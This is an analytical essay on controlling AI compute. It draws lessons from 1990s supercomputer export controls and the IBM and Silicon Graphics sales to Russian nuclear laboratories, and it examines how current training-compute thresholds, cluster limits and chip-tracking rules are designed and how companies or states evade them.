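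In 1949 the United States and its allies founded CoCom, a committee that coordinated restrictions on trade with the Soviet bloc. Until the mid-1980s, exporting almost any computer to a communist country required explicit approval. Goodman and colleagues considered the policy effective "beyond reasonable expectations" and knew of few cases in which a hostile state had secretly acquired and used a powerful Western computer. They could not have known about acquisitions that stayed secret, but so few companies made these machines, and in such small numbers, that a missing one would have been conspicuous.

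In 1984 the United States agreed with Japan, its main competitor in the field, to control supercomputers jointly. The two governments first used an unpublished list of about ten machines. Later they set a performance limit, which they had to keep raising. They measured it first in Mflops, or millions of FLOP per second, and then in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, a roughly equivalent unit. The figures below come from Goodman and colleagues and from *Export Controls* (1998), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. Those for 1999 come from Arms Control Today's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center*.

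| Year | Performance above which controls applied |
|---|---|
| 1984 | 100 Mflops |
| 1988 (proposed) | 160 Mflops |
| 1991 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| 1996, Russia and China | 2,000 MTOPS for military users, 7,000 for civilians |
| 1999 (announced), Russia | 6,500 MTOPS for military users, 12,300 for civilians |

The Cray-1, a supercomputer of the 1970s, had a peak speed of 160 Mflops. A speed of 10,000 MTOPS is 10 billion operations a second, and one H100 can do about 100,000 times as many on 16-bit numbers.

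Goodman and colleagues proposed a method for choosing the limit. They argued that a limit makes sense only if some important military problems require powerful computers, hostile countries have the skill to work on those problems, and the computers have features that make them possible to control. The limit should then be set above the performance of machines that nobody can realistically keep from spreading, but no higher than the performance at which the important military uses begin. A higher limit would release the machines that officials want to withhold.

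In mid-1995 they put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They found a cluster of military research uses starting at about 7,000 and another of battlefield uses at about 10,000, which left some room for a useful limit. But they expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade, so they recommended a review at least once a year.

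### How ordinary machines caught up

Personal computers were the first to be freed from control. In the 1980s manufacturers around the world sold millions of them through many shops and dealers, and officials had no practical way to track each one. The Commerce Department lifted controls on the first models in January 1985 because it could not enforce them, even though the machines might still have been useful to an adversary.

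Workstations, the more powerful desktop machines that engineers used, caused the same trouble a few years later. In 1991 the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* described fixed supercomputer thresholds as obsolete. On Bill Clinton's first visit to Silicon Valley after the 1992 election, a Silicon Graphics employee challenged him to raise the supercomputer limit because the company's workstations now exceeded it.

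Buyers could also build a powerful system after the sale by adding processors to a machine that had room for them (scaling) or by connecting many ordinary computers into a cluster. A computer might therefore leave the United States below the limit and later exceed it without the manufacturer's knowledge. GAO asked government agencies whether any country of concern had done this to American machines in violation of the rules, and they provided no evidence of it. One option GAO wanted officials to study was judging each computer by the highest performance it could reach after upgrades.

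Evading the limit became easier as ordinary machines improved. Goodman and colleagues described the extra time, effort, money and know-how that evasion required as a premium, and said it fell rapidly for machines below the lower bound. AI chips in late 2026 are at the other extreme, with a premium of several hundred per cent. A handful of firms control their production, as was once true of supercomputers. But substitutes are worth watching, since James found Chinese buyers converting gaming graphics cards to AI work.

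GAO doubted that the supercomputers of 1995 were as uncontrollable as the Stanford study claimed. The study gave no empirical evidence and never calculated the cost of control. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated foreign sales, and Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls, so Russian or Chinese buyers could not easily find another supplier. Officials also could not explain why they had set the limit for military users at 2,000 MTOPS when their key study classed everything below 4,000 as uncontrollable.

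GAO seems right about the quality of the evidence, and the Stanford researchers seem right about the trend. A machine can be easy to buy in Stuttgart or San Jose and still hard to get to a weapons laboratory, at least in quantity, so the Commerce Department somewhat missed the point when it dismissed GAO's concern with foreign suppliers as a Cold War concept. By 1998 a follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, judged the controls still viable "although much weaker than in the past".

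### The machines that reached Russia's nuclear laboratories

Under the January 1996 rules, exporters decided for themselves whether they needed a licence. For sales to Russia and China, the need for a licence depended on whether the customer was civilian or military, which companies often could not tell. The number of licences the Commerce Department approved fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, while 77 powerful computers went to China without individual licences. Within about a year of the change, two American firms had supplied computers to Russia's main nuclear weapons laboratories.

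In the autumn of 1996 Silicon Graphics sold four computers to Chelyabinsk-70, a weapons laboratory where scientists had designed most of Russia's warheads. The Wisconsin Project's *Russia's Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers* reports that each could reach 4.4 billion operations a second with extra processors. That is roughly 4,400 MTOPS, which was below the limit for a Russian civilian but more than twice the limit for a weapons laboratory, so whether a computer that fast exceeded the limit depended on who was buying it.

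Silicon Graphics (1997) said the buyer had described civilian uses, such as modelling water pollution and the atmosphere, so the company believed it needed no licence. A vice president added that the company had not known Chelyabinsk-70 was a nuclear site. This is hard to believe, since a Commerce Department guide for exporters had listed the laboratory's business as nuclear weapons in 1995. Around the same time, the White House refused licences to Hewlett-Packard and IBM for similar sales to the same laboratory.

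The IBM case involved more deliberate concealment. USIS Washington File's *IBM Unit Fined $8.5 Million for Computer Exports to Russia* (1998) reproduces the Justice Department's account. IBM's Russian subsidiary began negotiating in 1995 with an agent for Arzamas-16, another weapons laboratory, and in February 1996 IBM applied to export one large computer there. IBM planned to ship it from Germany, which refused in May. Around then the subsidiary began separate talks with an affiliate of the agent about a network of smaller computers. In September it sold the affiliate 16 computers, and switches to connect them, for about $1.5 million. They travelled through the Netherlands and reached the laboratory by lorry. The subsidiary then supplied one larger machine, worth about $600,000, which left for Russia in February 1997.

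According to *IBM Unit Admits It Made Illegal Sales* (Miller, 1998), IBM's subsidiary told headquarters that the machines were for oil field research. But one of the subsidiary's employees later helped install them at Arzamas-16.

In January 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, told the press about the purchases of both the Silicon Graphics machines and an IBM supercomputer, and said that Russia would use simulations to design warheads without breaking the test ban treaty. His announcement exposed his suppliers to prosecution but did his ministry little harm. Russia also maintained that American negotiators had promised it access to supercomputers in return for signing the treaty, which the Clinton administration denied. If Russian officials believed they had been promised access, they objected to the rule as well as seeking military strength.

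### What the penalties achieved

IBM's subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 and paid a criminal fine of $8.5 million and a civil penalty of $171,000, the largest that the law allowed. The sales had brought in $2.1 million. Even if all of that had been profit, they would have been worth the risk only if the subsidiary put its chance of being caught below about 20%. If profit was a fifth of revenue, which is only a guess, that threshold falls below 5%.

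IBM made the sale anyway, possibly because the people who arranged it would not have to pay the fine. A salesperson might gain a bonus or a promotion within months, while the company paid the penalty nearly two years later. Company penalties may therefore work mainly by persuading head offices to supervise their staff. IBM said afterwards that it had tightened its internal controls abroad.

Silicon Graphics paid later and paid less. According to BIS, it pleaded guilty in 2003 and agreed to a criminal fine of $1 million and a civil penalty of $182,000, which also settled some unrelated violations. The middlemen in the shipments to Arzamas-16 received even smaller penalties. *Fines Assessed for Illegal Transshipment of Computers to Russia* (2002) records a $40,000 penalty for a Texas company that re-exported computers from Germany and $20,000 for a Russian national who arranged transport for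 one shipment. For someone who would earn $5,000 if undetected and lose $20,000 if caught, the job is profitable on average as long as the chance of detection is below 20%.

A ban on exporting would have threatened the manufacturers much more than any of these fines. BIS's *IBM East Europe/Asia Ltd. Fined $8.5 Million for Illegal Exports* (1998) shows that officials suspended the two-year ban they imposed on the subsidiary. Silicon Graphics's three-year ban on exports to Russia was also suspended. IBM had cooperated fully, which was a reason for leniency, but other exporters could reasonably have concluded that the government was reluctant to use its strongest penalty.

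Russia paid no fine and at first refused to return the machines. In September 1999, almost three years after the first IBM computers arrived, the two governments announced that Russia had moved the 16 machines from the weapons laboratory to a civilian computing centre. Diplomacy secured the move after the prosecution could not, though the laboratory may well have finished its most urgent work by then. Analysts believed the IBM computers could reach about 10,000 MTOPS. Under the limits that Clinton announced in July 1999, a Russian civilian would soon be able to buy a system that fast without a licence. The weapons laboratory would still have needed one, but a patient state could have looked for a civilian institute to buy the system instead.

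### The choices open to an evader

An evader can obtain chips, rent them, stay below the threshold or find a way to need less compute. Brokers mostly help evaders obtain chips, the method Arzamas-16 relied on. The main defences against this are licences, records of each sale and checks on where chips end up. However, the American location checks of the 1990s could confirm only that a computer was in the right building, not what it was calculating.

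Renting computing power suits firms in a hurry and criminals without much money. Tracking chips does not help against evasion through renting, so the cloud provider has to check who the customer is, who owns it and, as far as possible, what it is running.

A customer may stay below a threshold by splitting one large job or purchase into several smaller ones. The 16 networked computers at Arzamas-16 show why officials should add up related purchases and ask what the machines can do together. They should add up related training runs in the same way. In the Russian case, such a rule alone would have made no difference, because the seller knew the sale needed a licence and did not apply for one.

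The last option is to reduce the compute needed, by using better algorithms or by training a model on a stronger model's answers. Inspecting chips or customers will not detect this. Governments can respond by testing what finished models can do and revising the threshold as methods improve.

Evaders move between these options as prices and risks change. Chinese companies that lost access to data centres abroad in November began renting computing power in China instead, and others are buying domestic chips. The designer of a limit who closes one route should estimate how much the next cheapest route would cost different evaders.

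## Setting a limit that is hard to get round

The designer of a compute limit has to choose what to measure, where to set the threshold, what to add together and when to revise it. A poor choice on any of these can let a developer get round the limit without breaking the law.

### What to measure

Most existing rules are based on the number of FLOP used in a training run. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article that supports such rules, notes that developers can estimate this figure before training and regulators can verify it afterwards. Large runs also cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold does not affect universities and small companies. But verifying the figure requires access to the developer's records. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures, with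 no independent technical check.

Regulators can measure the capacity of a cluster instead. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100s. Inspectors can count chips without knowing what they are computing, and a limit on capacity applies to running models as well as training them.

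The difficulty is defining a cluster. The order covered only machines with fast network connections between them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts the minimum speed at 100 gigabits a second, while Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, gives 300 for both the order and the BIS rule proposed under it. Leaving out machines with slower links mattered little when nobody could train a large model over them, but it matters more now.

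Memory is a third possible measure. A chip's memory holds the model while the chip works on it, so a cluster's memory limits the size of model it can easily train. Rahman notes that every cluster rule so far has defined size by speed alone, and recommends registering any cluster that exceeds either the speed or the memory (1,280 gigabytes) of 16 H100s.

Rahman expects this to burden few people, because a standard server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes. But by Rahman's figures, each chip in Nvidia's newer GB200 system has 192 gigabytes and more than twice the speed of an H100. Eight such chips would exceed both limits, so the rule could soon cover some ordinary servers unless somebody revised it.

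### Counting the FLOP in a training run

Developers have no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most estimates cover only pre-training, the large run that gives a model its general abilities. A rule that counted only pre-training would encourage developers to move work into later stages.

The EU counts more than that. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) don't bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They describe two ways to estimate a run. One uses the hardware:

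FLOP = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. The other method, for many language models, uses the model itself:

FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. One of the Commission's example models has 3.8 billion weights and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Another has only 600 million weights but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. A limit on FLOP therefore covers both large models and small models trained on very large amounts of data.

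Developers should generally count all the compute that contributes to a model's abilities. This includes compute used for fine-tuning, which adjusts a model after pre-training, and for making private synthetic data, which is training material that a model generates. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Developers can leave out compute used for public synthetic data, failed experiments and safety tests. Excluding safety tests is sensible because a developer close to the threshold would otherwise have a reason to run fewer of them.

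The guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision, whereas TPP gives an 8-bit operation half the weight of a 16-bit one. A developer therefore can't reduce its count under the EU rule by switching to lower-precision numbers.

The EU allows compute estimates to be wrong by up to 30%. An estimate of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be acceptable even if the developer had used 1.04 × 10²⁵, slightly over the EU threshold. That seems tolerable when crossing the threshold creates a duty to test the model, but a ban would need a larger safety margin.

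Developers must estimate a model's total compute before pre-training begins, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep monitoring the total throughout the model's life. This makes it harder for a company to claim afterwards that it crossed the threshold by accident.

### Where to set the number

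The four rules and proposals in the table below set general limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundredfold difference. The figures come mainly from Rahman.

| Rule | Training compute | What it requires above that level | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Safety evaluations, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Transparency and incident reports, with penalties of up to $1 million | Enacted in 2025 |
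| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for mainly biological sequence data | Reports to the government on safety tests and security | Revoked in 2025 |
| Treaty proposal by Scher and co-authors | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for fine-tuning | A ban, with monitoring from 10²² FLOP and registration of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Proposal only |

Training DeepSeek-V3 took an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have been illegal under the treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but is below the EU threshold. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, which would put both above the EU threshold and below California's.

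The right limit depends partly on what happens to a developer that exceeds it. A reporting rule that catches a harmless model creates some unnecessary paperwork, while a ban stops anyone from having the model. That is a reason to set a higher limit for a ban, but proposed bans differ widely. Koopmanschap and Barten list four treaty proposals with an absolute cap on training. The cap is 10²⁴ FLOP in the proposal by Scher and co-authors, 10²⁵ in another, and 10²⁷ in the other two. This thousandfold range suggests that nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous.

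A single compute threshold also suits some kinds of model better than others. The EU threshold applies only to general-purpose models. The Commission's usual test is whether a model was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A weather model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would be outside the rules. A specialised model of viral genomes would probably be outside them too, however large it was, which is a serious gap if the concern is biological weapons. Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for biological models, but even that would have excluded the protein model AlphaFold 2, which was trained with less.

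The EU can correct some cases in which its threshold misclassifies a model. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is equally capable or has an equivalent impact. A developer contesting its model's classification bears the burden of proof and must comply while the Commission decides. It can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission treats those as a way of managing the risk rather than evidence that there is none.

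### What a ceiling of 12 million TPP allows

A limit on capacity does not directly limit the size of a training run, because a developer can run the same chips for longer. The US rule of November 2026 on renting chips to Chinese companies sets such a limit by requiring a licence above 12 million TPP.

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the ceiling equals about 758 H100s. Each can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second at peak. At 40% utilisation, in 30 days they would perform

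758 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP

At that rate a developer would reach the treaty proposal's cap of 10²⁴ in 39 days, the EU's 10²⁵ in about 13 months, and California's 10²⁶ in more than ten years.

A GB200 chip performs 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, according to Rahman, which gives it a TPP of 36,000. Only about 333 of these chips would fit under the ceiling, but together they would also perform about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP in 30 days. The totals match because TPP is proportional to speed, so faster chips don't allow more computing under a TPP ceiling, whereas they would under a ceiling on the number of chips.

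Precision does change the result, because both chips run twice as fast on 8-bit numbers and the EU counts those operations in full. A developer that trained entirely in 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about six and a half months. A ceiling in TPP therefore can't be converted to a threshold in FLOP at a fixed rate.

Thirteen months is also a long time to train one model. While a slow run continues, competitors can start later with better chips, better methods and more money, and still finish first. Rahman uses a formula from Epoch AI for the longest run that makes sense:

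longest useful run, in years = 1 / (growth of hardware + growth of software + growth of spending)

The growth rates are natural logarithms of yearly multiples. If each year chips improve 1.37-fold for the same money, training methods improve threefold and spending grows 3.5-fold, the result is 1 / (0.31 + 1.10 + 1.25) years, or about four and a half months.

In that time, a cluster at the 12 million TPP ceiling could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, roughly the amount used to train DeepSeek-V3. A developer that depended on one such cluster could still train a substantial model, but with far less compute than the largest training runs use.

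A treaty that slowed the whole industry would make longer training runs more worthwhile. Rahman assumes that under Scher and co-authors' proposal, hardware would improve by 6% a year and software by 50%, while spending would grow by 3%. The longest useful run would then last about two years, enough for the same cluster to perform 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Designers of a strict international regime should therefore assume that evaders will use longer runs.

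### Structuring and what to add together

Structuring means splitting an activity into parts that each fall below a threshold. The term comes from banking, where people break up large cash transactions so that the bank won't report them. Suppose a rule applies to training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP or more, and a developer trains one model using 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP from each of four cloud providers. No provider sees a run above the threshold, but the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

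Aggregation rules require somebody to add the parts together. The EU puts this duty on the developer and counts compute by model. The European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after pre-training starts, whether before or after release, as work on the same model, so a company can't restart the count by renaming an updated version.

The count is harder to define when a different company modifies the model. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a covered model as a new one, with its own duties, if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Thousands of small modifications would not have brought any new duties.

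Limits on capacity need to apply to the combined capacity of multiple sites. The November 2026 rule counts "linked data centers" together, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites whose network connections let them pool their machines and data and operate as one. The law firm advises operators with several sites to check whether the definition covers them, and considers the aggregation method one of the main points on which companies should send comments to BIS.

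A test based on network links is fairly easy to apply, but it can miss sites that serve the same customer but are not linked closely enough to count as one. A rule could also add up capacity by customer, by common ownership or by the model being trained. Each of these methods would catch more structuring, but would require information that an individual operator often lacks. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) consider a run split between cloud providers difficult to detect unless the providers share information.

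Aggregation can also be too broad. If a rule required registration above 16 H100s and counted all the chips under one owner together, a university whose departments each had a small server would have to register, even if the departments never worked together. An exemption for groups that can show they train separate models would reduce this problem but add paperwork.

### Training across many sites

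Distributed training makes structuring more practical, but most companies that train this way have ordinary reasons. The largest runs need well over 100 megawatts of power, which is hard to obtain in one place, and OpenAI and Google have already trained models across several data centres. A regulator shouldn't treat the use of several sites as evidence of evasion.

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates all the sites, from decentralised training, in which volunteers or strangers contribute chips without a central coordinator. A rule can require the organisation behind a distributed run to add up the compute used at all its sites, but in a fully decentralised run nobody would have that duty or be able to switch the run off. When they wrote, no project was fully decentralised, though some aimed to be.

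Rahman models training runs above present thresholds on clusters too small to require registration, and finds them feasible at extra cost. The paper also rates possible countermeasures:

| Countermeasure | Against private evaders | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location verification | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
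| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Rahman recommends the top four and rejects the other two. These ratings are one researcher's judgement, because nobody has tested the measures against a real evader. Rahman's most specific estimate is that the memory limit would make an illicit run of 10²⁵ FLOP about 50% more expensive and force the evader to use more sites, which would give inspectors and informants more to find.

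Registries that record who holds each chip are effective against distributed training, because distributed training is inefficient and so needs more chips in total. But most chips already in use lack the features needed to confirm their location, and Rahman expects this to remain true for as long as those chips last.

Whistleblower programmes need no new hardware. An evader with many sites must employ many people to install and maintain the machines, and any of them could report it. The US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who report export violations, and Rahman suggests similar rewards for reports of unauthorised training. These rewards would be less useful against a foreign state, whose employees have more to fear and no easy way to claim the money.

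The modelling is uncertain. The largest published run of this type used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU threshold. Rahman calibrated the main assumptions on smaller experiments and extrapolated them to models 10 to 300 times as large. Some assumptions favour the evader, such as plentiful good training data and a willingness to risk detection for years. Others are deliberately pessimistic, and the methods may improve. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the figures above 10²⁶ FLOP much less certain.

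Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, and credits Aaron Scher, the treaty proposal's lead author, with extensive feedback. These ties don't make the analysis wrong, and its conclusion is awkward for the proposal, which set its registration limit low to prevent distributed training.

Distributed training changes where developers can use chips, but it does not reduce the number they need. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls to remain relevant. They also expect the companies with the most compute to stay ahead, because those companies can adopt any improvement in distributed methods too.

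### How efficiency gains erode a threshold

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years

compute needed = original compute / gᵗ

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) reports that estimates of g range from 3 to 60. If g is 3, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need 10²⁶ / 9, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵, two years later. If g is 60, it would need only about 2.8 × 10²². *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites an older estimate that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, which makes g about 2.5.

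Even the low estimates imply faster change than officials faced in the 1990s. At that time, Goodman and colleagues expected the computers that nobody could control to become three or four times as fast in under five years.

A government that wants to keep a particular ability out of reach, such as help with a weapon, must lower its compute threshold as training becomes more efficient. If it instead wants to supervise whichever models are most advanced, it must raise the threshold as leading developers use more compute, so a single threshold can't serve both purposes for long.

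The EU rule is mainly of the second type. The European Commission defines "high-impact capabilities" as those of the most advanced models, and it expects these capabilities to change. According to a statement published by *AI Act Documents*, the drafters of the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. They warned that the threshold, which covered a handful of models when the Act passed, might soon fail to single out the intended models.

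France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, 2025). Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher concerned with safety, also supported a revision. But the Commission had not committed to one by April 2026, when Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) said that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. The rules became enforceable on 2 August (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

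The Commission can change the threshold without a new Act, but the law contains no formula or timetable for doing so. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. On Epoch AI's estimate, the higher threshold would exempt even GPT-5 from the presumption of systemic risk.

An automatic formula would be more predictable for companies, but nobody knows what rate to put in it. To keep the threshold at the same level of ability after one year, a government that started at 10²⁶ would have to cut it to 3.3 × 10²⁵ if g were 3 and to 1.7 × 10²⁴ if g were 60. A scheduled review based on tests of recent models seems better, provided the law specifies who must do it and by when.

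Lowering the limit can't work indefinitely. Barnett, who also works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks controlling compute would become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett's proposed regime would therefore restrict research that makes training more efficient or easier to distribute. That would be much more intrusive than counting chips, and Barnett acknowledges that countries would find it difficult to verify each other's compliance.

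### Compute spent after training

Training thresholds also become less effective when developers use more compute to run a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives pre-training compute as an example of a measure that went wrong. Early rules relied on it, but the compute used to answer each question has since become more important, and so has reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its attempts.

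The EU's wider definition solves part of this problem. It counts compute that changes a model's weights, so it includes reinforcement learning but not extra compute used when the model is run. Ansari notes that even the most detailed technical defence of the EU threshold leaves enforcement at that stage as an open problem.

How much this matters depends on how much extra compute a dangerous task requires. Barnett suggests that a task requiring a lot could be performed only on large clusters, which a strict regime would already be monitoring. If the task requires little, regulators would have to monitor far smaller machines, because a model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a few.

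A ceiling on cluster capacity covers some of the gap because it applies however the chips are used. It limits how many copies of a model a developer can run at once and how long each can work on a problem. But it does not affect a customer who owns no chips and uses someone else's model over the internet.

### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer benefit from compute that someone else has used. The developer asks a stronger model questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model can gain some of the stronger one's abilities with a fraction of the compute.

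The European Commission doesn't require developers who distil a model from a stronger one to count the compute that trained the stronger model. This applies even when the two count as the same model, as they may when a company distils its own. Developers should count the compute used to generate the stronger model's answers if those answers are private, but this is usually far less. A distilled model can therefore be much more capable than one would expect from its official compute total.

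Counting the stronger model's compute in full would have problems too. Developers often don't know how much compute another company's model took, and AI-generated text is so common online that almost any new model learns from some of it.

Kryś and colleagues say distillation could drive the spread of AI capabilities. Limits on chips do little to stop it, because a developer copying a stronger model doesn't need the chips that trained it. The companies that run the stronger models have the best defences, since they can look for suspicious patterns of use and close accounts. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it probably helps developers catch up more than it helps them take the lead.

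### Whether training compute is a good proxy for risk

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds a clear lack of consensus on whether laws should use training compute thresholds. Some researchers support well-designed thresholds. Others, such as Hooker, want to avoid them because they consider them poor proxies for risk, and a third group would accept them only alongside measures more closely tied to risk.

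The critics have a good point that compute does not reliably predict what a model can do. More compute steadily reduces a model's error when it predicts text, but its practical abilities improve less regularly. Early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, and then performance rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers reply that such jumps are an illusion created by all-or-nothing scoring, but that scoring is often appropriate, for instance when testing whether a self-driving car crashes. If dangerous abilities also appear suddenly, nobody will be able to calculate in advance where to set the compute threshold.

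Ansari summarises Carey's legal objection that the EU, by making "systemic risk" the trigger for its strictest duties, left private companies to decide much of what the term means.

Defenders of compute thresholds concede much of this. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* accepts that compute is an imprecise measure that misses some risks, and recommends using a threshold to select models for closer examination. The advantage of a compute threshold over most alternatives is that regulators can apply it before training starts, because they can learn a model's planned compute then but can't test its abilities until it exists.

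Other measures have weaknesses too. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a proposal by the Commission's research centre to count a model's users. This would identify models with a wide influence on society, but it would miss a model that a few people used to design a weapon. It also wouldn't work for a new model, which has no users yet. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* suggests that a threshold based on both compute and test results might work better than one based on either alone.

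The filter argument is persuasive for reporting and testing duties, because a later examination can correct the filter's mistakes. It gives less support to an outright cap, because a model that is never built can't be examined. Supporters of a cap would answer that examination may come too late. Barnett argues that once a dangerous model exists, it may be impossible to prove to other governments that every copy is gone. People convinced by this will accept a cap that stops many harmless models, but they still have to show that models just above the cap are likely enough to be dangerous. The treaty proposals disagree by a factor of a thousand, which suggests that nobody has yet shown this.

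## Keeping track of the chips

A limit on who may own AI chips works only if somebody knows where the chips go after the first sale. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and companies such as Super Micro build them into servers, usually eight to a machine. A server may then pass through a distributor, a freight company and a warehouse before anyone switches it on. Diversion, which means moving lawfully sold chips to a forbidden user or place, can begin at any of these handovers.

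| Handover | Main checks | Who performs them |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer to server maker | Performance rating, list of banned customers | Chip designer |
| Server maker to buyer | Ownership and end-use screening, export licence where needed | Seller, then BIS if the seller applies |
| Seller's country to buyer's country | Shipping documents, labels | Freight companies, customs officers |
| Arrival at the data centre | Head count, serial numbers, on-site inspection | Seller's compliance staff, BIS officers, local police |
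| Later resale or removal | Licence for re-export, repeat inspections | Owner, BIS |

Companies that earn money from the sale perform most of these checks. BIS sees a transaction in advance only if the seller applies for a licence.

### Which sales need a licence

The exporter calculates the chip's TPP and then considers the destination and the buyer. In January 2026, BIS introduced case-by-case review for chips bound for China, but only for those with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip moves data in and out of its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 is below both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed the TPP limit by a wide margin, so BIS still refuses them by default.

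Some of the conditions protect American customers. The applicant must certify that the sale will not delay any US order, and that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers have received. If US customers had received 400,000 H200s, for example, Chinese customers could receive up to 200,000, enough for ten clusters of 20,000 chips.

The applicant must also list any remote users based in China, Russia, Iran or a few other places. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment before it leaves the United States. The test confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the application stated, but it doesn't show where they go after export. To keep track of them, BIS depends largely on the Chinese customer's own security and screening.

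The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to users inside China and Macau. By default, BIS still refuses re-exports from third countries and sales to Chinese companies' foreign branches. On paper, a Chinese company therefore has a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia.

Since November 2023, the rule on foreign branches has required a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the requirement into the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the scheme's new requirements, and some exporters asked whether the 2023 requirement had lapsed too.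 *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (BIS, 2026), issued on 31 May, confirms that it had not, but for the year before that an exporter could have honestly misread the rule or pretended to.

BIS can also change its policy quickly. It made the January change without public consultation, as the law allows. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, expects Congress to pass the AI Overwatch Act by the end of 2026. According to *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026), the act would write the restrictions on selling Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months.

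Until November 2026, when BIS extended the licence requirement to five more countries, a seller needed no licence to supply a Singaporean company in Singapore. The control therefore depended entirely on whether the company really was Singaporean.

### Megaspeed and the limits of ownership screening

Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, was for years one of Nvidia's bigger customers. McGuire, drawing on reporting by the *New York Times*, writes that its ownership changed in November 2023, three weeks after the US government tightened its rules to cover Chinese companies wherever they operated. Ownership passed from a holding company belonging to Alice Huang, who later ran Megaspeed, to a newly formed company in Singapore. Four days after the transfer, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider.

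At that point Megaspeed had no customers and no experience running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a large commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba, received billions of dollars in financing and bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Suppliers shipped the chips without a licence because Megaspeed was formally a Singaporean company.

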